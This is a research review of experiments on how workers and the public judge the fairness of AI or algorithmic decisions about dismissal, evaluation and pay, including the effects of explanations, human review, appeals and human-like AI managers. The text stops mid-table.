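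However, the evidence for a difference between humans and the algorithm is not very strong. Workers who faced a minimum placed about as many sliders whether a human or the algorithm had imposed it. The difference arose because workers without a minimum did somewhat better in the algorithm group, and that group had already been faster in the practice round.

Dorner and Fellner-Röhling then gave each worker 100 points and let them send any amount to the employer. The employer received three times that amount and could return some of it, so sending points was a sign of trust. Workers who had faced a minimum were less likely to send anything, whether the employer or the algorithm had imposed it. But only 23 workers sent nothing, and facing a minimum did not clearly change the amount workers sent.

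Fairness ratings can also stay the same while effort falls. Strobel gave 254 workers 120 points each, worth $1.20. As a stand-in for effort, they chose how many points to give up for a manager, who would receive double that number. Workers whose contribution reached a threshold earned another 120 points as a bonus. In what Strobel calls the automated version, the manager set the threshold before seeing the worker's choice, as someone configuring a program would have to. In the other version, the manager set it afterwards.

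Workers gave up about 51 points in the automated version and 62 in the other one. Yet 81% considered the procedure fair in the automated version and 84% in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Workers seem to have given less in the automated version because they expected a lower threshold, but managers set similar thresholds in both. Strobel's experiment provides little evidence about reactions to machines, because a person chose the threshold in both versions and no AI took part. It does show that an employer could be getting less effort even if a staff survey found no complaints about fairness.

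In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) studied a task closer to ordinary paid work. They asked 208 people in the United States to write captions for 20 images and told them that either a graduate student or ChatGPT would judge the captions. Each caption in the top 30% for its image earned a $1 bonus, and workers competed only against others with the same kind of judge. The two groups therefore earned the same on average, so workers expecting one judge to be more generous cannot explain the results.

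Workers with an AI judge wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, compared with 229) but spent less time on them. They also pasted text into 20% of captions, compared with 10%, which suggests that more of them were using outside help such as a chatbot. Among captions of the same length, those written for the AI judge were worse, whether people or ChatGPT graded them. But longer captions tended to get higher marks, so human graders gave the captions written for the AI judge slightly higher marks on average, while ChatGPT still gave them lower ones.

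An employer might well accept that trade, because grading every caption by AI cost $11.67, not counting a day of programming, while paying three graduate students to do it cost $6,480. Workers reported that a high score from ChatGPT would please them a little less than one from a person (4.1 compared with 4.4 out of 5). Almog and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why people took less care.

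More recent evidence suggests that the effect depends on how much people care about the work. Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, recruited 1,491 volunteers to write messages asking for donations to a food bank. Volunteers who cared less about food shortages spent 12–14% less time writing if they expected an AI system, rather than people, to judge their message. Among more committed volunteers, the choice of judge had no detectable effect. The main reason for the drop in time seems to have been doubt that AI could recognise a good message, more than concern about fairness.

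Some volunteers could earn up to a dollar depending on their score, plus $10 if their message was among the best 20. The bonus made people write for longer, but it did not remove the gap in writing time between AI and human judges. If anything, the gap was larger with the bonus, at 23 seconds compared with a statistically insignificant 7 seconds without it. That would make sense if people doubt the AI's judgment, because a bonus for quality is worth less to someone who thinks the judge won't notice quality. The effects on the messages themselves were small, since extra writing time improved them only slightly.

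A week later, Abel and colleagues told the volunteers whether their message had scored above or below the median and invited them to write a campaign slogan for no extra money. Among those told they had scored below the median, people with an AI judge put less effort into the slogan than people with human judges, although the difference was statistically significant only among volunteers who had not been eligible for a bonus. Among those told they had scored above the median, there was no significant difference. A disappointing rating thus seems to have discouraged people more when it came from AI, whereas in the Minecraft study people reacted less strongly to a disappointing rating from the rule-based AI.

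## Why do some experiments favour the machine and others the human?

The experiments conflict partly because they measure different reactions, and partly because some involve bad news and others good news. People tend to feel less respected, and more like a number, when software judges them. But they often think software is impartial, and impartiality matters most to them when a decision goes against them.

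An early explanation, from Lee (2018), is that people distrust algorithms in tasks they think need human judgement. Chugunova and Luhan (2024) summarise the reason in *Ruled by robots*. People think algorithms lack intuition and subjective judgement, so algorithms seem less fair and trustworthy in "human tasks". Deciding whom to fire seems to be such a task. If this were the whole explanation, people should favour the human in nearly every experiment on dismissal, but in Corgnet's laboratory they reacted worse to human bosses.

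### Feeling like a number

In *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) studied what people think an algorithm misses. In the first of their five experiments, 199 online participants judged a company that was promoting or laying off half its workforce. Either an algorithm or the division managers chose the people, considering "a variety of factors". On a seven-point fairness scale, participants gave the managers 4.92 and the algorithm 4.21, a gap of half a standard deviation.

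Participants thought that the algorithm used more factors than the managers did, about seven and a half on average compared with six. They thought that both considered numbers such as hours worked and client billing to a similar degree. But they expected the algorithm to give less consideration to leadership skills, attitude towards clients and potential (4.53 out of 7, compared with 5.43 for the managers). Newman and colleagues call this perceived reductionism. People assume that an algorithm reduces them to a set of measurements and so cannot take the context of those measurements into account.

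Giving the algorithm richer information did not remove the gap. In another of the experiments, 197 students read about a yearly performance review that could affect pay, promotion and, in some cases, dismissal. Either a manager or an algorithm evaluated the same sales figures, customer surveys, overtime records and a video in which employees explained what they had achieved and what had got in their way. Students still rated the algorithm's review as less fair (3.87 compared with 4.35) and agreed more strongly that it would, for example, reduce them to a number.

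The gap was much smaller when people thought about their own employer. Newman and colleagues emailed the staff of a large private university about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs, raises and pay cuts, and 1,654 people completed the survey. Staff rated the process 3.35 for fairness if an algorithm ran it and 3.52 if a human resources team did. This difference is about a tenth of a standard deviation, which only a large study could detect. Staff were not keen on either process, as both scores are below the midpoint of the scale. The difference was slightly larger between a process that emphasised numbers such as hours worked (3.30) and one that emphasised qualities such as leadership (3.58), whether the human team or the algorithm ran it. These are opinions about a proposal that the university never introduced, and only about 16% of the staff responded.

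Part of the objection seems to be that an algorithm's evaluation is disrespectful, even if it is accurate. Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver*, measured perceived respect and freedom from bias separately in four studies of Americans. Two of the studies were about hiring, but they used real experiences. In one, 195 people had met both an AI and a human evaluator while applying for the same job, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to recall one of them. Those who recalled the AI gave it 3.80 out of 5 for respect, while those who recalled the human gave 4.30. The scores for freedom from bias were closer, at 3.68 for the AI and 3.96 for the human.

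In the other two studies, people imagined a performance review at a bank or an insurance company. Across all four studies, people rated AI evaluation 0.75 standard deviations lower than human evaluation on respect and 0.35 lower on freedom from bias. When Chun and colleagues adjusted for how respected people felt, AI's disadvantage on bias disappeared, and in the bank study it reversed, so that AI seemed less biased than the manager. Some complaints about biased algorithms may therefore be complaints about disrespect. But the researchers did not vary respect, so it is unclear from this adjustment which feeling came first.

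In the insurance study, participants also thought that AI took less account of their individual characteristics (2.74 compared with 3.23), and this statistically explained most of the loss of respect. The study came four years after Newman and colleagues' work and used a different measure, but its result fits their account well.

Shin, Choi and Kim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Human Resource Management (HRM)*, studied a closely related feeling that they call organisational dehumanisation. Choi compares it to being a single bolt in a large machine, according to CUHK Business School's *Would you trust AI to decide your pay rise?* In three experiments, nearly 700 online participants imagined an AI system or a human manager deciding on their promotion or reviewing their performance. They felt more dehumanised, less committed to the company and more inclined to leave when they imagined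 the AI system.

The effect was stronger when the imagined company had a collaborative culture. Choi's explanation is that using AI for major decisions can feel like a betrayal in a workplace that claims to value people. If so, a firm that calls its staff a family may face more anger over AI-assisted layoffs than a firm that talks only about results. This is a guess, because none of the three experiments was about firing.

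### Why bad news can seem fairer from AI

The same coldness can work in the AI system's favour. *For me or against me?* (2024), the paper on which Chao and Choi based the summary of their six experiments, argues that people who get what they want rarely ask how the decision was made. People who don't get it look for signs of bias in the decision-maker, and few of them expect software to be biased against them personally.

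In the first two experiments, participants imagined a dispute with a colleague over credit for a project. Among those who lost, the AI system scored higher for fairness than a human resources manager, by 0.72 points out of 7 among 177 students and by 0.53 among 421 American adults. Among those who won, the AI system scored slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Two of Chao and Choi's experiments included a firing. Participants imagined that they worked for a transport company and had caused a car accident by speeding on the way to cover a colleague's shift. An AI system or a human resources manager then let them off, suspended them for three months or fired them. The researchers ran this study first with 248 Americans and then with 638 people from other countries, mostly in Europe and Africa.

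In both samples, people who imagined being fired thought the AI system fairer than the manager. Those who thought the decision-maker fairer were also more willing to accept the decision and felt more committed to the company. Neither sample showed this pattern for the suspension or for being let off. If participants were spread evenly, about 150 imagined being fired by AI and another 150 by the manager, several times as many as at Triton. This is the best evidence so far that people can see a firing by AI as fairer than one by a manager.

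This evidence covers only a narrow kind of fairness, though. Participants were asked whether the decision-maker was fair, unbiased and impartial, so two of the three questions concerned impartiality, which people tend to credit to software. The scale did not measure whether people felt respected or felt like an object. The results for acceptance and commitment are also indirect. AI seemed fairer, and people who saw more fairness were more accepting. Overall acceptance might barely change if people also disliked some other aspect of being fired by AI.

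In one experiment that measured behaviour, 218 students clicked on dots as fast as they could, and either an AI system or a research assistant supposedly assessed their practice round. The researchers told everyone that the result was unsatisfactory and that they had to practise five more times before the final round. Students thought the AI system was less emotional and therefore fairer, and those who saw their assessor as fairer scored higher in the final round, after adjustment for their first score. The researchers did not find the same links for perceived objectivity, which suggests that the AI system's apparent lack of emotion mattered more than any belief that software is accurate. But these links are weaker evidence than a direct finding that students worked harder under AI would be, and extra practice is very mild bad news.

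In the last experiment, 1,092 people imagined being denied a bonus, and some of them first read a warning that AI can learn to copy the biases of human managers. The paper's figures do not clearly support the summary's claim that this warning removed AI's advantage. They compare each group with the average of all three groups, not directly with the group that had a human manager. Converted into direct comparisons, they imply that the AI system scored about 0.29 points higher than the manager on fairness without the warning and about 0.16 points higher with it. Both the remaining 0.16-point lead and the 0.13-point drop could easily be due to chance. The warning may have weakened AI's advantage, as the paper also acknowledges, without removing it.

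### Why good news feels better from a person

*Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) found a rather different pattern among consumers in ten studies of decisions such as whether a company accepted someone's application. People were less pleased to be accepted by an algorithm than by a person. When they were rejected, it mattered less whether an algorithm or a person had decided.

Yalcin and colleagues think the reason is that people find it easier to take credit for an acceptance when a person made the decision than when an algorithm did, while rejected people look for a cause outside themselves in either case. Puntoni, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton, in *How do customers feel about algorithms*, that customers who get bad news blame the decision-maker whether it is a person or an algorithm.

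The two teams disagree on whether people see AI as fairer after bad news. But both found that AI compares better with a human after bad news than after good news, and the average ratings at Triton followed the same pattern. *Fairness Vs. Sociability* (Choi and Chao, 2021), an early version of Chao and Choi's research, reported that people reacted better to bad news from AI because it seemed fairer, and worse to good news from AI because it seemed less sociable.

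Self-interest may explain why the outcome matters so much, since people tend to see decisions that benefit them as fairer. In three experiments on financial decisions, Miazek and Bocian (2025, *When AI is fairer than humans*) found that this bias was weaker when AI decided, because people liked AI less and thought it had less of a mind. People would then give a human decision-maker more credit for good outcomes and more blame for bad ones. This would also fit the Minecraft study by Dong and colleagues, in which workers reacted less strongly to disappointing ratings from a rule-based AI.

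It could also explain an apparent exception. In Newman and colleagues' first experiment, the gap between managers and the algorithm did not differ significantly between layoffs and promotions. But the participants were onlookers with nothing to gain or lose, so self-interest would have had little effect on their judgments.

*For me or against me?* offers another explanation for why its results differ from Yalcin and colleagues'. The consumers stood to gain something new, such as membership, whereas the imagined employees could lose something they already had. Being fired is a loss, so on this view people should judge AI relatively kindly for it. The idea is plausible, but no one seems to have tested it by varying gains and losses within a single experiment. The participants at Triton also imagined already having a job, and they did not prefer the algorithm after bad decisions, though some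 of those decisions denied them a gain, such as a promotion.

### Choosing the algorithm and then liking its decisions less

People may also prefer an algorithm in advance and then be less happy with its decision. In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, 212 people, nearly all students, took part for real money. Most earned tokens through luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros) and talent (a reasoning puzzle). The researchers then paired them, and each person said whether a human or an algorithm should decide how to redistribute the pair's tokens.

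The human was another participant, who received a flat fee and was told to be fair. The algorithm copied the judgements of 506 people in an earlier survey. For example, when one person had earned tokens through effort and the other had not, about 76% of those surveyed left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm did the same with a probability of 76%.

In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, participants chose the algorithm over a human 63% of the time. To test whether they were trying to avoid a biased human, the researchers had everyone pick a favourite from two paintings. In one version they revealed the picks, so a human could favour someone who shared their taste. Participants still chose the algorithm 63% to 65% of the time, whether they could gain or lose from such favouritism. Fear of bias therefore does not seem to explain the choice, although taste in paintings is a weak source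 of bias compared with race, age or an old quarrel with a manager.

When participants saw the results, they rated the human's decisions about a quarter of a point higher out of 7 than the algorithm's for both fairness and satisfaction, after adjustment for what they had gained or lost. Consistency had a much larger effect, since a redistribution that followed no recognisable principle of fairness scored 1.4 points lower for fairness, whoever made it. The algorithm made such redistributions more often than the humans did (13% compared with 3%) because it drew its answer separately for each type of token.

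These results are compatible because participants first chose between two ways of deciding, before they knew how the decision would affect them, and later rated a particular result. An employee might likewise vote for an algorithm to choose whom to lay off and still dislike its choices. The field experiment on MTurk found roughly the reverse. People disapproved of AI managers in principle but did not react worse when they had one. People's opinions about a method are therefore a poor guide to how they will react to its decisions.

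In one analysis, participants were more satisfied when a human decided than when a machine did, unless they had lost tokens. This fits the pattern that people are relatively hard on humans after bad news. But the evidence for this difference was weak, and it did not appear in a larger analysis that included participants who had not chosen their decision-maker.

### Which differences between the studies matter?

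The table compares experiments on work and pay. "Rule" means whether participants heard how the AI system would turn information into a decision.

| Study | Decision | Human alternative | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newman and colleagues (2020), first experiment | Imagined layoffs or promotions of other people | Division managers | No | Human fairer |
| Bankins and colleagues (2022) | Imagined good or bad decisions about oneself | Own line manager | No | Human better suited, and people felt less like objects |
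| Corgnet (2023) | Dismissal in a laboratory | Boss with a free choice | Yes | Milder reactions to the algorithm |
| Chun and colleagues (2024), fourth study | Imagined performance review | Senior manager | No | Human more respectful, no clear difference in bias |
| *For me or against me?* (2024), accident studies | Imagined firing after an accident | Human resources manager | Partly: past cases and company policy | AI fairer |
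| Chugunova and Luhan (2024) | Redistribution of real earnings | Another participant | Partly: survey answers about fairness | Algorithm chosen more often but rated less fair |

Whether the outcome is good or bad has the clearest effect. For people who are personally affected, bad news usually shrinks the human's advantage over AI, and in some studies it puts AI ahead. This makes AI look better in studies of firing than in studies of promotion. But bad news does not always put AI ahead, as Triton shows, so other differences must matter too.

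The results depend partly on what the researchers asked. People rate AI worst on respect, dehumanisation and suitability for the task, and best on impartiality. The same people could therefore favour AI when asked only about bias in firing, but favour the manager when asked about dignity. This does not explain every result, because Newman and colleagues simply asked how fair the process and its outcome were, and people rated the human as fairer.

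Which human the AI is compared with probably matters as well. Chun and colleagues found that the gap in respect between AI and a human manager was about 0.9 points out of 5 when the manager supervised the employee's work, but only 0.45 when it was a senior manager the employee had no particular reason to know. AI also did well against human resources managers in *For me or against me?* and against strangers in Corgnet's laboratory experiment. A good supervisor, unlike a stranger, has seen the employee's work and knows about problems such as a sick child or a broken machine. But these studies differ in many other ways, and people in the real job interviews felt considerably more respected by human evaluators than by AI, even though those evaluators were probably strangers too.

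Whether the stakes were real does not explain the difference, because experiments with real stakes and experiments with imagined decisions have each produced results favouring both sides. Corgnet used real consequences and found milder reactions to the algorithm, while Chugunova and Luhan used real money and found slightly better ratings for the human. In a hiring experiment by Newman and colleagues, 213 students expected an actual video interview that could lead to job opportunities. When they knew little about how the evaluation would work, they thought an algorithm was about as fair as a human. However, the real stakes in these experiments were all much smaller than losing a career.

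Evidence is mixed on whether people favour AI because they expect humans to be biased. *For me or against me?* cites a 2022 Pew survey of Americans. Among respondents who saw racial and ethnic discrimination as a problem in hiring and performance evaluations, 54% thought AI would make things fairer and 13% thought it would make things worse. So people who already distrust managers may well welcome AI. But fear of favouritism cannot explain all of AI's advantage after bad news, because AI also had an advantage in the accident scenario, where the manager had no rival colleague to favour. The possibility of bias also did not affect which decision-maker Chugunova and Luhan's participants chose.

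People seem to judge AI more favourably when it follows a clear rule, though the evidence is indirect. The workers in Corgnet's experiment could see why they had lost, and Chugunova and Luhan's participants cared much more about consistency than about who decided. In education, *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?* (2024) found that college students thought AI grading was fairer than teachers' grading because it seemed more transparent. The students who read about the performance review still preferred the manager, but they had not been given a clear rule. They knew exactly what data the algorithm would use, but not how much each item would count.

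Growing familiarity with AI also does not seem to explain the conflict, because both reactions have so far persisted as AI has spread. Newman and colleagues first submitted their paper in 2018, long before ChatGPT, but Chun and colleagues and Shin and colleagues reached similar conclusions in 2024 and 2025. On the other side, Choi and Chao reported the advantage for bad news in 2021 and found it again in studies published in 2024. Chugunova and Luhan's paper is also from 2024, but they were presenting the project by 2019, so it is weak evidence about people who now use chatbots every day.

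## Do explanations, human review or human-like features change the judgement?

A good explanation often makes an AI system's bad decision seem less unfair, though not necessarily fair. People like human review when they compare ways of making decisions, but some experiments found no benefit from it once people had received a decision. Giving the software a human name and face has had weak and inconsistent effects. Nearly all of this evidence concerns hiring, promotion or bonuses.

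A remedy can also make people feel better about a decision without improving it. The woman in the warehouse, for example, ended up in the bottom ten because a clerk mistyped her attendance. Her employer could give her a reason, have a manager sign the list, or have a friendly avatar deliver the news. Any of these might soften her reaction, but she would still lose her job over a typing error. The decision becomes fairer only if someone finds the error and takes her off the list.

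### Explanations

For *Rejected by an AI?* (2025), researchers at the University of Graz asked 921 Austrians to imagine applying for a job as a senior marketing manager. Each person read only one scenario, in which the interview questions felt too personal and the application ended in a rejection email. Either a human recruiter or an AI chatbot had interviewed the candidates and chosen who went through. Half of the participants got no reason for the rejection, while the other half learned that the successful candidates had at least 15 years of relevant experience, including senior management.

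When AI had decided, the explanation raised the perceived fairness of the outcome from 1.86 to 2.18 out of 5, and ratings of respectful treatment by about half a point, to 2.21. People rated an explained rejection by AI as fair as an unexplained one by a human, and slightly more respectful. When the human recruiter gave the explanation, people thought the process was fairer, but their view of the outcome hardly changed. The paper's summary is therefore not quite right that explanations helped whoever decided.

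The explanation improved judgements of the AI more than judgements of the human, although participants at Triton had seemed less likely to expect one from an algorithm. Perhaps people appreciate reasons from software more because they don't expect them.

But no version scored well. Even the human recruiter who gave a reason scored only 2.32 for the fairness of the process, below the midpoint of the scale. The reason was also unusually good, since it was relevant to the job and hard for the applicant to dispute. An employer may not have as good a reason for a dismissal. If the software counted a worker's medical leave against her, an honest explanation would probably make her angrier, much as Chen and Horton's workers were less willing to accept low pay when given a selfish reason for it.

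General assurances can backfire too. Piercy and Baumler had nearly 250 people complete an online job application and then accepted or rejected them, according to University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* (2025). Giving a specific reason, such as a missing qualification, made the decision seem fairer. Some participants instead read that the decision-maker had made 1,000 hiring decisions and was known to be unbiased. This claim helped when a manager made the decision, but it made an algorithm's decision seem less fair. Piercy concludes that companies are best off saying little about their use of AI, "whether or not that is the just thing to do".

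That advice may protect a company's image, but it would not help the woman in the warehouse. If her employer tells her only that her attendance was poor, she can't do much with that. If it tells her she missed 14 shifts since January and she knows she missed four, she can point out the error, though she would still need someone with the power to act on her objection. Employees know their own records far better than job applicants know their rivals' records, so a precise explanation could do more to correct mistakes in dismissals than in hiring.

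### Human review

Köchling, Wehner and Ruhle (2024), in *This (AI)n't fair?*, asked 280 German workers to imagine that their employer was assessing them for a career programme with mentoring, more responsibility and a pay rise. In different versions of the scenario, a committee of managers decided alone, the committee decided with the help of an AI evaluation, or AI decided alone. Workers thought the process less fair when the committee used AI, and the drop was about twice as large when AI decided alone. They were also less satisfied with the process and felt it intruded more on their privacy.

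Keeping a human in charge of the final decision therefore seems to recover about half of the perceived fairness lost by using AI. This estimate is rough because Köchling and colleagues compared each AI version with the human committee and did not report a direct test between the two AI versions. The comparison also somewhat favoured the committee, because in one of the three human-only scenarios the committee looked at no staff data, such as absences or overtime, whereas the AI system always did.

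Job seekers also strongly prefer a human decision. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather have evaluate them. The systems differed at random in six features. The table shows how much each change raised the probability that people chose a system.

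| Change to the hiring system | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| The system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| Rejected applicants can ask a human to look again | 15.6 |
| Applicants can choose a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
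| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

The study also tested why people want a right to appeal. If they want it only to correct mistakes, they should value it more when the system makes more of them. Appeals could correct three times as many mistakes in a system that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants as in one that wrongly rejects 10%, yet people valued the right to appeal about equally in both. Wang and colleagues think applicants partly value the right for its own sake, perhaps because it shows them respect. Alternatively, people may have just counted the attractive features without considering how they affected one another.

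Either way, employers could get credit for an appeal that achieves nothing. Wang and colleagues told people only that an appeal was available, not how often appeals succeeded. They also cite a 1990 study in which people thought a decision was fairer if they had a say, even when their say came too late to change anything.

In other experiments, human involvement did not clearly make decisions seem fairer. The Kansas applicants' views of fairness did not clearly depend on whether the algorithm, the manager or the two together had decided, although Piercy had expected the combination to have the advantages of both. With about 80 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a gap of less than 0.4 standard deviations. Minecraft workers also found their ratings no fairer when human managers had seen an AI recommendation first. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating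 Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an earlier study in which being able to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, but human oversight had no detectable effect.

The timing of the question may partly explain this, as it seemed to in the redistribution experiment. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study were choosing how they wanted a company to evaluate them, whereas the Kansas applicants and the Minecraft workers were reacting to a result.

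The human's role probably matters too. In an experiment with 797 employees, Gescher compared full automation with three ways of combining people and AI. Not all three seemed fairer to employees than full automation. They thought the fairest was the one in which people and AI each did the parts of the evaluation they were better at.

### A reviewer or a signature?

"A human decides" can describe a careful review or a formality. A manager is likely to catch the typing error if she spends an hour on each of the ten names, checks the attendance score against the shift records, and can refuse to dismiss someone. She is unlikely to catch it if she has five minutes for the whole list and would have to justify any change to her own boss. None of the experiments above seems to have told participants how much time the human had or how often that person overruled the software, so they do not show whether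 people can tell real review from a formality.

Even a careful reviewer needs authority over how many people are laid off, as well as who they are. If the firm insists on ten layoffs, taking one worker off the list puts another on it. The selection becomes more accurate, but the reviewer can't question whether ten layoffs were necessary.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, held six workshops in which 23 managers and workers wrote and discussed stories about AI copies of managers. One worker insisted that a person must review any decision to fire, recruit or promote someone, because such decisions affect people's livelihoods. Another wanted a third party or a union to organise appeals, which would put the review outside the employer's control. A third doubted that a right of veto would work smoothly, and expected both managers and workers to use it for their own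 ends. The workshops can't show how common these views are.

### Appeals against losing work

No experiment seems to have tested how people react to an appeal after software has fired them. The closest real-world evidence comes from ride-hailing, where Uber and Lyft can end a driver's work on the app by deactivating the driver's account. It is unclear how many deactivations are automatic. Lyft told reporters that its safety staff review the evidence when a driver asks them to.

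Reported success rates for drivers' appeals in New York differ widely. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) describes a civil rights group's analysis of nearly 350 surveys of deactivated drivers. Of the 154 Uber drivers who had appealed, 95% reported that their accounts were still closed. But the Independent Drivers Guild, which helped set up Uber's appeals panel, claimed that 90% of the cases it opened the previous year had ended in reinstatement, more than 4,000 in total.

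Both figures come from groups with a stake in the issue. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which collected the surveys, was campaigning for a law against deactivation without just cause. Uber partly funds the guild, which opposed that law. The two figures may also describe different drivers, because someone still locked out has more reason to answer a survey about deactivation than someone who was back at work within a week. The guild's rate covers only the cases it opened, and drivers accused of crimes such as theft or assault while using the app can't use the panel.

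If the guild's figure is right, the appeals corrected many wrong decisions, but thousands of drivers lost income in the meantime. A very low success rate would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the companies rarely deactivate anyone wrongly or that nobody reviews the appeals properly. An outsider would have to examine the evidence in a sample of cases to find out which.

Drivers also need to know what they are appealing. In the survey, about 70% of drivers deactivated by Uber had received no prior notice. Seattle requires app companies to hand over the records behind a deactivation and to answer appeals within 14 days, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights*.

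### Human-like features

*When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises* (Fousiani, Cremer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a human-like design makes people more forgiving of an AI manager. In the first experiment, 258 British employees imagined working for a "robot manager". Some had Robo3000, a mechanical-looking machine that they could reach only by chat. Others had Lily or Noah Adams, a robot with a human face, an office on the same floor and a friendly manner. After two years, the manager had broken its promises, either by giving them no bonuses or raises despite excellent reviews, or by refusing them training, networking and time off.

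When the broken promises were about pay, employees rated the fairness of what they had received at 1.88 out of 7 under the machine-like manager, Robo3000, and 2.42 under the human-like one, Lily or Noah. The researchers think people expect a machine to get pay right and are more forgiving of something that seems human. When the promises were about training and support, the human-like manager had no such advantage.

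The result did not hold up well in a second experiment with 248 British and American employees. The gap for broken pay promises shrank from 0.54 points to 0.15, and the human-like design had no significant direct effect on fairness. The researchers had originally predicted that broken promises about support would seem less fair than broken promises about pay, but they reversed this prediction after seeing the first results. The second experiment used different promises and asked how such a manager would treat employees in general, which might explain the difference, but a simpler explanation is that the first result was partly luck.

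People in the human-like version rated the manager's human-likeness at only about 3.6 out of 7, even though the researchers had asked them to think of it as a person. Neither experiment included a real human manager for comparison.

Human-like features can also lead people to apply their prejudices about humans to AI. Cui and Yasseri (2025), in *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, put 556 Americans into teams of three to identify a robber from pictures. They told participants that a human or AI manager would award £0.50 to the best player, and described the manager as male, female or of unspecified gender. There was actually no manager, and the winner was random. Among participants who did not receive the award, average fairness ratings fell furthest when the manager was described as a female AI.

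It is less certain that gender was the reason. The table shows the estimated difference in fairness ratings (0 to 10) between people who did not receive the award under each manager and those who received it from a male human manager.

| Manager who withheld the award | Women's ratings | Men's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Female AI | −3.5 | −2.9 |
| AI of unspecified gender | −3.6 | −2.0 |
| Female human | −2.2 | −2.6 |

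Women judged the AI manager of unspecified gender as harshly as the female one, and men judged the female human nearly as harshly as the female AI. The figures combine the disappointment of losing with the effect of the manager's label. If participants were divided evenly, only about 30 women and 30 men missed out under each kind of manager, so the differences between the rows are imprecise. Still, the results give employers little reason to expect that bad news from an AI manager will be easier to take if the manager has a woman's name.

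Some participants in Hu and colleagues' workshops preferred a cartoon or a glowing orb to a realistic copy of their manager, because it seemed less deceptive. Workers also disliked not knowing whether a message came from the manager or the software. That uncertainty would matter more in a dismissal, when the worker may need to find out who made the decision and who can reverse it. Fousiani and colleagues warn that treating software as a person could blur accountability. A dismissal from Lily Adams would be based on the same scores as one from Robo3000, but a worker who forgave Lily more readily might be less likely to ask for the records.

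## How do customers and the public judge the company?

People tend to think less of a company that lets an algorithm make decisions about its staff, mainly because this seems disrespectful to the workers. They are less angry when a company replaces jobs with machines than when it moves the jobs abroad. Many employers seem to believe that blaming AI for layoffs sounds better than admitting to money trouble. There is little evidence on whether customers agree, and most workers are sceptical.

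Suppose a local newspaper reports the ten layoffs at the firm with 100 staff. If customers read that a program ranked everyone and the bottom ten lost their jobs, they might ask whether that was a decent way to choose. If they read instead that the firm bought software to answer customer queries and no longer needs ten of its support staff, they would be more likely to ask whether the layoffs were necessary and whether the firm was telling the truth about them.

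### When an algorithm chooses who goes

Yan and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments and found that onlookers judged companies less ethical when algorithms, rather than people, made personnel decisions. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) summarise the reason in *AI-washing*. People's objection was deontological, meaning they thought that using an algorithm broke a duty, in this case to treat employees with respect, however good its decisions were.

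*Is It Fair to be Accurate?* (Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yan and colleagues found that algorithms seemed to violate this duty unless the company had adopted them to be fair to employees rather than for its own efficiency. Both summaries give the direction of these effects but not their size, so they don't show how much a company's reputation would suffer.

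If onlookers object even to good decisions, an employer can't win them over by proving that its software is accurate. Similarly, Chun and colleagues found that lack of respect was a bigger problem than bias for people who had imagined or remembered being evaluated by AI. Changing the employer's stated motive would be easier, but a company can say it wants to end favouritism when it mainly wants to save its managers' time.

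In McGuire and De Cremer's *Algorithms, leadership, and morality* (2022), slightly fewer than 176 participants judged a moral decision by a leader in an organisation. The leader was an algorithm, a human, or a human the researchers described as humble. Participants thought the algorithm's decision was less fair, less trustworthy and less legitimate. Those who had these doubts tended to be less willing to accept the decision and to have a lower opinion of the organisation.

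The humble human did no better than the ordinary one. McGuire and De Cremer conclude that people prefer human leaders mainly because they are human, not because they have particular virtues. That may be right, but with fewer than 60 people in each group (if the groups were equal in size), the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of humility smaller than half a standard deviation. It also tested leaders' moral decisions in general, so it is only indirect evidence about dismissals.

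Onlookers may judge a company that automates dismissals more harshly than the dismissed workers do. Newman and colleagues found that onlookers thought managers were fairer than an algorithm, but in *For me or against me?*, people who imagined being fired thought the AI system was fairer. The two studies differ in many other ways, and neither measured both groups' reactions to the same dismissal. Still, an employer that automates dismissals because workers seem to take them calmly might upset its customers.

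### A biased algorithm or a less accurate one

Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues tested how onlookers judge an employer's choice of algorithm, and one of their three experiments was about dismissal. Participants in Britain read about FloCos, a fictitious company choosing between two versions of an AI system that analysed performance reviews and suggested whom to keep and whom to dismiss. One version was very accurate at detecting weak performers, but men were more likely to keep their jobs than women with equally good reviews. The other was less accurate but gave men and women with equal reviews the same chance of keeping their jobs.

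The researchers randomly varied which version FloCos chose. They then measured condemnation (feelings such as anger, contempt and disgust towards the company) and praise (feelings such as gratitude and admiration). The other two experiments applied the same design to hiring. The table gives the average scores out of 7.

| Decision | Condemnation, biased version | Condemnation, unbiased version | Praise, biased version | Praise, unbiased version |
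|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal (110 people) | 2.87 | 2.16 | 1.57 | 2.40 |
| Hiring (113 people) | 2.58 | 1.74 | 1.73 | 2.32 |
| Hiring, unbiased version 90% accurate | 2.27 | 1.43 | 1.74 | 2.73 |
| Hiring, unbiased version 60% accurate | 2.33 | 1.75 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

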